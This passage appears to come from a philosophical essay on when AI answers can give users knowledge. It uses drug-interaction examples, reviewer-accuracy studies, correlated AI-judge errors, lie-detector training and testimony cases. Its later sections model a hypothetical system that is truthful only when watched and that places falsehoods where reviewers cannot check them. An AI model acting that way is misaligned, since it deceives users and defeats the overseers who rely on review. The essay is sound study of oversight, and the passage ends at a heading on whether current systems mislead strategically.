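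Vandenburgh accepts that some inputs cannot be secured. Anyone can post on social media, for example, so a model that looks for fake accounts there may have to be robust itself. The open web presents a similar problem. Developers have mostly worked on one version of it, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a page or document it will read. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that success in resisting such attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent in its own tests. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks and estimated that, with 15 attempts per scenario, 8.5 per cent would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

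These figures are of little use for estimating Marta's risk. Gray Swan tested whether planted instructions could make a model take harmful actions, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. The false pages about simvastatin contain a false statement about two drugs but no instructions, so a model that ignored every planted instruction could still repeat the statement.

### Confining a system to questions it answers well

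Restricting where an AI system is used can also reduce the risk of error. A health authority could allow doctors to use Vandenburgh's Covid detector, which mistakes SARS for Covid, only where SARS is rare. The detector would work as before, but its correct diagnoses could now be safe, meaning that they could not easily have been wrong.

A developer could do the same with a chatbot. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the system gave false answers to 60 of the 900 easy questions and 40 of the 100 hard ones. Suppose the developer finds this pattern in testing and makes the system decline the hard questions. The share of false answers falls from 10 to 6.7 per cent before any review. If the reviewers do as well on the easy questions as they did before, 0.5 per cent of the released answers are false, compared with 2.3 per cent when the system answered everything.

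The restriction leaves the answers to easy questions unchanged. But if Marta had asked a hard question, she would have received no answer, whereas without the restriction she would have had a 40 per cent chance of receiving a false one. She would have believed it, because she cannot tell hard questions from easy ones. A safety theorist who counts the other questions she could easily have asked should therefore say that the restriction has brought her closer to knowledge.

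Restricting the questions a system answers also helps a reliabilist decide which group of questions to count when judging its reliability. If the system answers only questions about common drugs, its answers form a narrower and less arbitrary group. The reliabilist still has to choose, since the system may do worse on some common drugs than on others.

All this depends on whether the developer limits the system to questions that it answers well. The developer can identify those questions only by testing the system's accuracy. The software must also sort new questions correctly. If it mistakes a question about a rare antibiotic for one about a common antibiotic, Marta may receive the kind of answer that the restriction was meant to prevent.

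### A locked clock can still be wrong

Restricting access to an AI system can prevent tampering, but it does not correct flaws the system already has. A system that gives the same warning for every pair of drugs would still do so if nobody could tamper with its sources. Better security also would not fix the X-ray model that relied on the space above patients' shoulders.

A simple formula shows the limit. Let *f* be the share of answers that are false when nobody interferes. Let *t* be the share of questions on which someone manages to tamper with the inputs, and suppose that tampering always produces a false answer and is as likely on one question as on another. The total share of false answers is then

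*f* + *t*(1 − *f*).

Perfect security reduces *t* to zero but leaves *f* unchanged. If *f* is 1 per cent and *t* is 5 per cent, securing the inputs reduces the share of false answers from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent. If *f* is 40 per cent, the share of false answers falls only from 43 to 40 per cent. Security is therefore most valuable for a system that is already accurate.

Restriction can sometimes create knowledge when a belief already has a good basis. Suppose Henry is looking at a real barn in a county full of barn facades. If the county removed the facades, he could know by looking that it is a barn, because his belief already depended on seeing a real one and only the nearby errors had to be removed. If he had been guessing with his eyes shut, removing the facades would not have helped. A competent reviewer can do more than this for an inaccurate system, because she has her own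 evidence about which answers are true.

### What the limits on GPT-6 Astra were for

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

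OpenAI limited both who could use GPT-6 Astra and what they could use it for. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that some cybersecurity customers would get it first and other paying customers later, while people on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan would not get it at all. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that Business and Pro customers were already receiving it by the next day. The limits on use were more substantial. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations of a security flaw, and that safety systems can stop work that looks like offensive hacking. OpenAI also reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

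OpenAI wanted its safeguards to stop malicious people from using Astra for attacks and to stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the safety of the launch, and factual accuracy is not among them. OpenAI also limited use in a field where Astra is very capable, since the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws. A developer who wanted to keep a model away from questions it answers badly would have restricted other fields.

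Astra seems to be more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, Astra made substantially fewer errors. On HealthBench Professional, a test based on clinicians' uses of AI, Astra scored 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5. But these results would be the same whoever was allowed to use Astra. If Marta had been on the free tier at launch, the limit on users would have kept the more accurate model from her, though OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for that limit.

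Companies have since restricted models for similar reasons. Google at first withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, to a limited number of security customers. At the end of that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Restricting a model for safety or security may be justified, but it doesn't give Marta any new reason to believe what the model tells her about her drugs.

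### What restriction can cost

Cutting an AI system off from the web blocks both false pages and corrections. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Without access to newer sources, the model could not have provided a drug warning issued in August. Web search also roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on the HalluHard benchmark. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to become much better at finding information as they gain access to specialised services now closed to them.

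A short list of regularly updated sources avoids some of this loss. But if the regulator's leaflet contained a mistake, a system that read nothing else would repeat it, while one with wider access might find a hospital's page that contradicted it. The company has to weigh the risk of planted falsehoods against the risk of missing facts or uncorrected mistakes, and the balance may be different for drug interactions, which change slowly, than for product recalls.

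The restriction does less harm if the system's answers mention what it cannot do. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a web search, disabled the search tool, and measured how often their final messages failed to mention that it was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. If Marta knew that the system could not search the web, she could ask a pharmacist about recent warnings. Otherwise, she would probably assume that the answer was up to date.

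Restricting users can also leave fewer people to find mistakes. Many people had used OpenAI's earlier models, and some had recognised and flagged false answers, so OpenAI could test Astra on those errors. A few hundred users would probably flag fewer errors, on fewer subjects. Outsiders can still test a restricted model, but they may concentrate on the danger that led to the restriction. For instance, Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Astra and its successor could break into a simulated company network. Those tests did not measure the accuracy of the models' answers about medicines.

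The number of errors that go undiscovered because a release is restricted therefore depends on who still has access. Excluding Marta loses few error reports about drugs, because she could not have recognised the errors. Excluding pharmacists would lose many more, and a release limited to cybersecurity teams excludes nearly all pharmacists.

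## How often do human and automated reviewers catch false answers?

In the invented example of 1,000 questions, pharmacists stopped 80 of the 100 false answers. Doctors in a similar position did much worse in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, though no real patients were waiting for replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

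These doctors had medical training and saw every draft, so a lack of medical knowledge or unreviewed drafts can't explain the faults they missed. Trust may be part of the reason, since 90 per cent of them called the drafts trustworthy. The test was small, and doctors might take more care with real patients, or less with a full inbox. A draft can also be faulty because it leaves out something vital, even if every sentence in it is true, so the share of faulty drafts that doctors miss is only a rough guide to the share of false answers they would miss.

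Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human reviewers reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. The task is probably easier because the software only transcribes speech, and a reviewer can compare the note with a recording or her own memory. Omissions were still harder to find than mistakes because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing.

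### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. The clearest measurement, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

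| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. They also disagreed with about 18 per cent of the correct suggestions, so a system that relied on them to block wrong grades would also have blocked many correct ones.

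Correct suggestions may have helped reviewers, which could explain part of the gap between the two columns, so a comparison with unaided work is more informative. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without advice. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, and that AI explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

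A reviewer who defers in this way no longer makes errors independently of the system. One remedy is for her to answer the question herself before she sees the system's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and doctors deferred especially strongly when its explanation came first. But a pharmacist who works out her own answer to every question does nearly as much work as she would without the AI.

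Another remedy is to warn the reviewer when an answer looks doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors trained in AI. Each assessed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. The control group saw only the advice, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of other families. The reasoning of the group with these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group's (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

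The trial measured the quality of the doctors' reasoning, so it does not show what share of the errors they caught. The errors may also have been unusually easy for the traffic light to detect. The researchers had planted them, so there was no particular reason to expect the other three models to make the same ones. Those models might also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

Some evidence does not point to deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients in which some doctors received material from a chatbot called PreA.

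The PreA trial's researchers then compared the clinical notes of doctors who had this material with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which they took as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, so the result reveals little about what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

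### Reviewers who do not know the subject

A company may not have an expert for every question. Debate is one proposal for helping non-experts judge answers. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In other sessions, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false in half of them. Accuracy in those sessions went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent,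 a change that could easily be due to chance.

Debate therefore helped, but guessing would have produced 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy started low partly because, by design, about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Confident judgments were also more often right. After reading a debate, people who were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, but little more than a quarter of judgments were that confident.

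An adviser who argues for the wrong side can make people's judgments less accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which asked people to judge claims about Covid-19, also found that debate worked better than a single adviser. When the adviser disagreed with their initial beliefs, the judges' accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent. Among judges whose views matched the scientific consensus, it fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent. An AI critic could similarly persuade a non-expert reviewer to withhold Marta's true warning.

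Both experiments also gave the judges an advantage, because a debate over a true and a false statement always includes someone arguing for the true one. A reviewer who receives one false chatbot answer may never see the right one.

Some AI judges did much better than people on the same material. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 90.4 per cent afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop may be due to chance. The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the researchers did not select these models for holding false beliefs. The results still suggest that a company without experts might do better to use an AI reviewer.

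### What AI reviewers miss

An AI reviewer is more likely to catch an error that is visible in the answer itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested this with small sets of five computer functions, each with one planted bug. Some bugs broke only a convention of the field. For example, one function called for aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although passing either should have been enough. Detection rates in these tests ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how much the code revealed and which family of models reviewed it.

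The sets were tiny, but the pattern could plausibly hold for other kinds of answers. An AI reviewer could detect that a reply about simvastatin contradicts itself, but might miss that a consistent, well-written reply conflicts with a guideline the reviewer does not have.

Reviewers sometimes notice an error and approve the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches, or changes to software, that looked right but were wrong. At its high-effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, including 16 whose defects it had named in its reviews. The study suggests that the model may have judged that the task did not require the affected behaviour. A reviewer of drug advice could likewise notice a false detail but release the answer because the detail seemed unimportant.

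AI reviewers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which response was better in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

Shared errors make a second model a much weaker reviewer. Suppose two such models are each wrong on 8 per cent of the pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64 per cent of the pairs, and the second model would catch 92 per cent of the first model's mistakes. If both are wrong 7.7 times as often as that, they are both wrong on about 4.9 per cent of the pairs. The second model would then share about six in ten of the first model's mistakes and catch only the other 40 per cent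 or so. It would also mark about 3 per cent of the first model's right answers as wrong.

Adding more reviewers helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a group is worth with the formula

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models *ρ* is 0.56, so together they are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, hardly better than their average of 92 per cent. Ten judges built from five smaller, freely downloadable models had a correlation of only 0.21, and were worth about 3.5.

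A reviewer model from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But in tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as closely correlated as Google's Gemini models were with one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Using a different kind of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that, on grading tasks, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model built specifically to make decisions.

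Some of this overlap may come from errors in the tests' answer keys. If a key is wrong, several good judges will disagree with it, and their disagreement will count as a shared error. Choosing the better of two responses also differs from deciding whether an answer is true. The exact figure of 40 per cent may therefore not apply to questions about drugs, but it would be unwise to assume that a second model's errors are independent.

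### Lie detectors in training

A lie detector can examine a model's internal activity while the model processes a response, whereas a reviewer usually reads what the model writes. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI used such detectors to train models to be more honest. They worked with conversations in which a system had been given a sensitive fact and could either disclose it or deceive the user.

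Their method has four steps:

1. They train a detector on responses already labelled truthful or deceptive.
2. The detector flags suspicious responses in the material that will be used to train the model.
3. A careful evaluator judges the flagged responses, and a cheaper one, who is often fooled by lies, judges the rest. The experiments simulated both.
4. The model then learns from these judgments.

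With a detector set to flag 99 per cent of deceptive responses, 34 per cent of the smallest Llama model's responses after training were deceptive and escaped detection. For the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, the figure was 14 per cent. Both figures are far above 1 per cent, so a detector's success rate on the training material is a poor guide to how often the finished model will deceive users undetected.

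False alarms depended on how closely the detector's training data matched the material it had to judge. With matching data, a detector that caught 90 per cent of lies flagged under 3 per cent of truthful responses for all but the smallest models. With data from another source, the false alarm rate exceeded 30 per cent for the Qwen models. A company that used such a detector to block answers could lose a similar share of the true ones.

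The detector also looks for deception, but a false answer need not be deceptive. If a model has learned from its training text that two drugs are safe together, it may repeat the mistake without any of the internal signs of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test whether their detectors would catch such honest errors. Their method may make all of the model's answers more honest by changing the model, but it does not check the answers that users receive, so a false one can still reach Marta.

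### How many answers does anyone read first?

Human review covers nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients, because a health professional decides what to send. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined how 75 professionals at a large New York health system handled these drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that received no response, and the professionals used 19.4 per cent of the drafts.

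*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting for 16 weeks, during which they sent 919 messages. They started from the AI's draft in 58 per cent of cases, but only 227 messages, about a quarter of the total, contained more than a tenth of the suggested text. Clinicians may have rejected drafts for their tone or length, so the share they discarded does not measure how many errors they caught.

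Neither study covers general chatbots such as the one Marta uses. These usually reply within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to read each answer first. The share of answers that anyone checks beforehand is probably close to zero, though this is inferred from the speed of the replies. Automated checks can keep up, but they may screen for problems that have little to do with truth, as OpenAI's safeguards against hacking in GPT-6 Astra do.

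### The thousand answers with measured rates

The next table uses the same 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, but replaces the invented pharmacists with reviewers from the studies. The calculations assume that these reviewers check every answer and that their success rates would be the same on this task, which is a considerable simplification. Where a study gives no rate for true answers wrongly stopped, the table keeps the invented 5 per cent. Non-experts are assumed to judge true and false answers equally well.

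| Reviewer | False answers stopped, of 100 | True answers stopped, of 900 | False share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pharmacists | 80 | 45 | 2.3% |
| People checking speech-recognition notes | 88 | 45 (assumed) | 1.4% |
| Doctors checking AI drafts | 33 | 45 (assumed) | 7.3% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46 | 159 | 6.8% |
| Non-experts after a debate | 58 | 382 | 7.5% |
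| A second leading AI model | 40 | 30 | 6.5% |

Only the people checking speech-recognition notes match the pharmacists. The others reduce the share of false answers from 10 per cent to about 7, and the non-experts also block more than a third of the true answers. If the doctors read only 5 per cent of the answers, about 9.9 per cent of those released would be false.

For a reliabilist, review comes closest to being enough for knowledge on easy questions. Of the 900 easy answers, 6.7 per cent are false before review. If the doctors catch the same share of false answers on easy and hard questions, 4.8 per cent of the released easy answers are false, compared with 32 per cent of the hard ones. At the catch rate from the speech-recognition notes, the figures are 0.9 and 7.9 per cent. In either case, a reliabilist could plausibly count the released easy answers as a source of knowledge, but mostly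 because the system was already fairly accurate on those questions.

The sensitivity condition is more demanding, because it requires that the reviewer would have stopped this particular answer if it had been false. Most of the doctors missed each faulty draft, so a doctor like them would probably have let a false warning through. The pharmacist with an accurate list of interactions would have stopped it. Review therefore comes close to meeting this condition when the reviewer has a trustworthy record and consults it. It falls much further short on questions that call for judgment, as the radiologists' results suggest.

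Safety theorists can accept a somewhat less reliable reviewer if the system itself could not easily have given a false answer. This may be the case when the question is about a well-documented pair of drugs, such as Marta's. When the question is about two rarely prescribed drugs, the system might easily be wrong, and the reviewer would have to provide most of the protection against false answers. A doctor who misses two-thirds of faulty drafts does not provide that protection, and neither does a second AI model that shares most of the first one's mistakes.

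None of these rates bears on what Pritchard's ability condition and internalism require of Marta herself.

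## Can a user learn from a system that is truthful only because it is watched?

A doctor who checks an AI system's drafts for mistakes can usually assume that the mistakes do not depend on whether she checks. That assumption fails if the system misleads people when nobody is likely to find out and gives true answers the rest of the time. Misleading people in this sense does not require intentions, only that the chance of someone catching a false answer affects whether the system gives one.

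Suppose training has left Marta's system tending to steer patients from clarithromycin to a rival antibiotic. If nobody checked its answers, it would tell every patient on clarithromycin that the drug was dangerous with her other medicines, whether or not it was. But pharmacists check its answers, and the company retrains any system that gives false warnings. So the system warns patients only when the danger is real, as it is for Marta. The pharmacists protect her mainly by keeping the system from producing false answers, whereas reviewers normally protect users by stopping false answers that a system has already produced.

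### Two of Lackey's liars

Jennifer Lackey's consistent liar, Bertha, has a neurological condition that makes her misperceive animals and lie about what she has seen. When she sees a deer, she takes it for a horse and then, intending to lie, reports a deer. The two faults cancel out, so her reports are reliably true. Lackey argues that someone who believes Bertha can know that there was a deer, although Bertha does not believe it. On Lackey's view, a hearer needs a reliable statement, whatever the speaker believes.

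In the opposite case, Lackey's almost-a-liar knows that what she says is true but would have said it even if it were false. For instance, a waiter might tell diners that the fish is fresh after watching it come off the boat that morning, but he would have told them so anyway. Lackey holds that the hearer does not gain knowledge here, even though the speaker has it.

Without the pharmacists, Marta's system would be like the almost-a-liar. Its warning about simvastatin would be true, but it would have given the same warning about a harmless drug. With the pharmacists, it is more like Bertha, because its warnings depend on the facts even though it has no tendency of its own to tell the truth.

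The system resembles Bertha only to a limited extent. Her two faults cancel out whenever she reports on an animal, but the system's truthfulness depends on whether the pharmacists could catch a false answer to the particular question. Suppose they have an accurate list of interactions between common drugs but no information about rare ones. The system would then resemble Bertha when a patient asked about simvastatin and the almost-a-liar when the patient asked about a rare drug. A warning about the rare drug might happen to be true, but the patient would not learn anything from it.

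Some philosophers deny that anyone can learn from Bertha. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* suggests that a hearer would first have to know about her condition. It makes a related point about Peter Graham's example of a man who grew up using "blue" for red and "red" for blue. He now wears glasses that swap the two colours, so his reports are true. A hearer who learned that the sky looked red to him would be alarmed, which suggests that she had been relying on a false assumption about him. Marta would presumably be just as alarmed to learn why her system was truthful. Robert Audi similarly objects that the creationist teacher's pupils take the word of someone who will deceive them when her job requires it.

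One possible answer is that the teacher only passes on the lesson from the school board, which does know it. Marta's system could likewise pass on the pharmacists' knowledge. But this answer covers only the warnings the pharmacists can check, so it doesn't help the patient with the rare drug.

### The guide at the crossroads

Juan Comesaña's counterexample to the safety condition also involves a source that could easily have misled someone. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he hires Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell guests the party is down the left road. Andy does not want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy at once, so that he can move the party to a house down the right road. One guest seriously considers coming disguised as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy correctly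 tells him the party is down the left road.

Comesaña thinks the guest knows where the party is, even though the guest could easily have worn the disguise, heard the same words from Judy and been wrong. If Comesaña is right, people can have knowledge without safety, and Marta may still know what a system tells her even if it could easily have deceived her.

*Safety*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, defends the condition by revising it. It starts from a version that Ernest Sosa published in 2002. Let I(P) be an indication that P is true, such as Judy's directions, and let → mean that the truth of one thing offers some guarantee of the truth of another. An indication can then support P in two ways:

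- outright, if I(P) → P; or
- dependently on a condition C, if C holds and [C and I(P)] → P, but I(P) alone does not guarantee P.

Judy's directions are a dependent indication, because they depend on the condition that the guest does not look like Michael to her. Sosa required anyone who believes something on the basis of a dependent indication to be guided by its condition. The guest is not guided by it, because he would have believed Judy whatever he was wearing. Sosa's version therefore cannot explain how he knows.

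*Safety* adds another way to meet the requirement, one that does not depend on what the believer is aware of. The condition must itself be safe, which means that it holds and, given how it came about, would also hold in every close possibility. The guest had already decided against the disguise when he met Judy. A decision normally settles what a person does, so he could not easily have turned up looking like Michael, and his belief is safe after all.

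The result depends on how the condition came about. Suppose the guest had tossed a coin to decide whether to wear the disguise. The coin could easily have landed the other way, so the condition would not be safe. *Safety* argues that people are then more inclined to deny that he knows. The same is true if Judy tosses a coin to decide whether to have the party moved.

The revision relies on a judgement about which facts to hold fixed. A few minutes before the guest made up his mind, the disguise was a close possibility. According to *Safety*, Bogardus explains the case in terms of timing, arguing that a risk from before the guest formed his belief should not count. The chapter also concedes that further details might show the disguise was still a close possibility when he reached the crossroads, and predicts that people would then stop thinking he knew. This makes the revised condition harder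 to refute but less useful for settling a disputed case.

For Marta, the relevant condition is that the system predicts the pharmacists would catch a false warning. Whether that condition could easily have failed depends on how the company has arranged the review. If a contract requires the review and several people would have to agree to stop it, it could not easily have been missing when she asked her question. Her belief can then be safe, even though the system would have misled patients without the review. But if the review software crashes several times a week and the system gives false warnings during each crash, Marta could easily have asked during one and received a false warning.

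Marta's case differs from the guest's because the party could have moved while Judy said the same words, but the interaction between Marta's drugs could not have been different. A safety theorist must therefore again count the other questions that Marta could easily have asked. During a crash, the system would warn patients about harmless pairs too. Even if her belief passes this test, it may not be knowledge, since *Safety* defends the condition only as necessary for knowledge.

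### When a skilled liar tells the truth

Fricker's *Unreliable Testimony* has a case closer to Marta's, because the speaker changes what she says to suit what she wants to hide. Cyril's wife, Maud, is having an affair. When she comes home late, she always tells him she was working at the office. This is usually true, but sometimes she has been with her lover. Maud lies well, and Cyril has years of evidence that she is honest. Fricker thinks that on the evenings when Maud tells the truth, Cyril knows she was at the office. Yet Maud could easily have been lying, and he would have believed her.

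Fricker compares Cyril to a woman who urgently needs medicine and reaches the chemist in time only because it happens to be late-closing day. She could easily have gone without the medicine, but she has it. Similarly, Maud knows where she was and tells Cyril, so he now knows too, even though he could easily not have found out.

If Cyril found out about the affair, he could no longer know where Maud had been just by taking her word for it. Fricker does not think this shows he lacked knowledge before, because learning something new can destroy knowledge a person already had. This is a good reply to the objection that Bertha's hearers would be alarmed to learn about her condition. Their alarm would show that they could not go on trusting her in the same way, but they could still have learned from her until then.

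Fricker proposes a view she calls approved-list reliabilism to explain the verdict on Cyril. People keep an informal list of ways to gain knowledge, such as sight, memory and the word of others. A method gets onto the list because people consider it reliable across the circumstances they are used to. A listed method gives knowledge whenever it works normally and leads to a true belief, even if local conditions are so unusual that it could easily have failed. On this view, Henry knows he is looking at a barn, as long as the fake barns are a freak exception.

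This proposal offers Marta less than it offers Cyril. It is unclear whether asking an AI system is on the list yet, and a system that is truthful only under review has a weak claim to be there, because it is not reliable in ordinary circumstances, when no one is reviewing it. Maud also has knowledge to pass on. If an AI system has none, Marta's knowledge has to come from the pharmacists or the researchers who discovered the interaction. Fricker thinks that people are least inclined to credit a hearer with knowledge when the speaker had none and was right only by chance. She is cautious about her own verdict, though, and doubts that any single theory fits ordinary judgements about such cases.

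Another example in her paper matches oversight more closely. A woman believes everything she hears, but a Guardian Angel follows her everywhere and steps in whenever somebody tells her something false. Her way of forming beliefs is reliable as long as the angel is there, but it is not what Fricker calls robustly reliable, since she would be easy to fool without the angel. Marta depends on the pharmacists in the same way, except that they can protect her only on subjects they know about.

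### Where would a strategic system mislead?

Whether the threat of review keeps a system truthful depends on what it stands to gain and lose. In a simple model, let *g* be the benefit of misleading a user successfully, measured in whatever the system's training has led it to pursue. Let *L* be the cost if someone catches the falsehood, and let *q* be the probability of that, as the system estimates it. The system misleads the user when

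(1 − *q*)*g* > *qL*, which is the same as *q* < *g*/(*g* + *L*).

If the penalty for getting caught equals the benefit of misleading, a system that is truthful only because it is watched misleads whenever its chance of getting caught is less than half. Reviewers who miss two-thirds of falsehoods, as the doctors did with faulty drafts, would deter it only if the penalty were at least twice the benefit.

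On this model, spot checks appear to work better against deliberate falsehoods than against honest mistakes. Suppose pharmacists read 5 per cent of the answers and recognise 80 per cent of the false ones they read. They would catch only 4 per cent of honest mistakes. But if the system cannot tell which answers they will read, every deliberate falsehood has a 4 per cent chance of being caught, and a penalty 24 times the benefit would deter them all. However, no finite penalty deters the system from a falsehood that the pharmacists could not recognise even if they read it, because *q* is then zero.

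This last point leads to an argument from selection:

1. A strategic system misleads users where it expects nobody to catch it.
2. Reviewers are least likely to catch it on answers that they cannot assess.
3. If the system can recognise those answers, its falsehoods will gather among them.
4. Reviewers can measure an error rate only on answers that they can assess.
5. The rate they measure therefore does not carry over to the answers that they cannot assess.

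Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions, and reviewers can assess 700 of each system's answers (these figures are invented). Both systems make honest mistakes on 2 per cent of the questions, but one also misleads users on 90 of the 300 questions whose answers reviewers cannot assess.

| System | False among the 700 | False among the 300 | Rate reviewers measure | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
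| Makes mistakes only | 14 | 6 | 2% | 2% |
| Also misleads selectively | 14 | 96 | 2% | 11% |

The reviewers cannot distinguish the two systems, however carefully they read the 700 answers. If *u* is the share of answers they cannot assess and *e* is the error rate on the rest, the overall share of false answers is between (1 − *u*)*e* and (1 − *u*)*e* + *u*. Here the range is 1.4 to 31.4 per cent. Better review of the 700 answers would give a more accurate estimate of *e* but would hardly narrow the range.

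Honest mistakes can also be more common on questions that reviewers cannot assess, since such questions are often difficult. But they usually become more frequent gradually as questions get harder, so reviewers can reasonably estimate the error rate on the hardest questions from the trend on easier ones. A strategic system could start giving false answers just where reviewers can no longer assess them, and reviewers could not predict this from the trend up to that point.

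The argument holds only if the system can recognise which answers reviewers cannot assess. Reviewers could try to prevent this by including questions that seem impossible to check but whose answers they already know, such as how an unpublished drug trial turned out. If the system could not tell these questions from the others, it would mislead on them at the same rate, and the reviewers could measure that rate. They could also keep a random sample of answers and assess them when better evidence became available. This would help only later users, unless the prospect of later checks deterred the system from misleading users from the start.

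Evidence about how the system arrives at its answers could also block the argument. Sanford Goldberg describes a baseball fan who always reports that the Yankees have won. When this is only wishful thinking, he fails to look his hearer in the eye and gives other signs. When he has read the result in a newspaper, he shows none of these signs. Goldberg argues that a hearer who would notice the signs can learn from the fan when he has read the result. One reply, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that her belief then rests partly on the signs and not just on the fan's word. That would not be a problem for an overseer, who only needs some sign that separates an AI system's sincere answers from its strategic ones.

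The argument does not apply if the system has no tendency to mislead, or if reviewers can assess every answer. It also gives Marta little reason to worry about her answer, because the interaction between simvastatin and clarithromycin is well documented and a pharmacist can easily check a warning about it. The risk is greater for a patient who asks whether a newly approved drug will harm her after ten years, because nobody has yet taken it for that long.

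### Do current systems mislead strategically?

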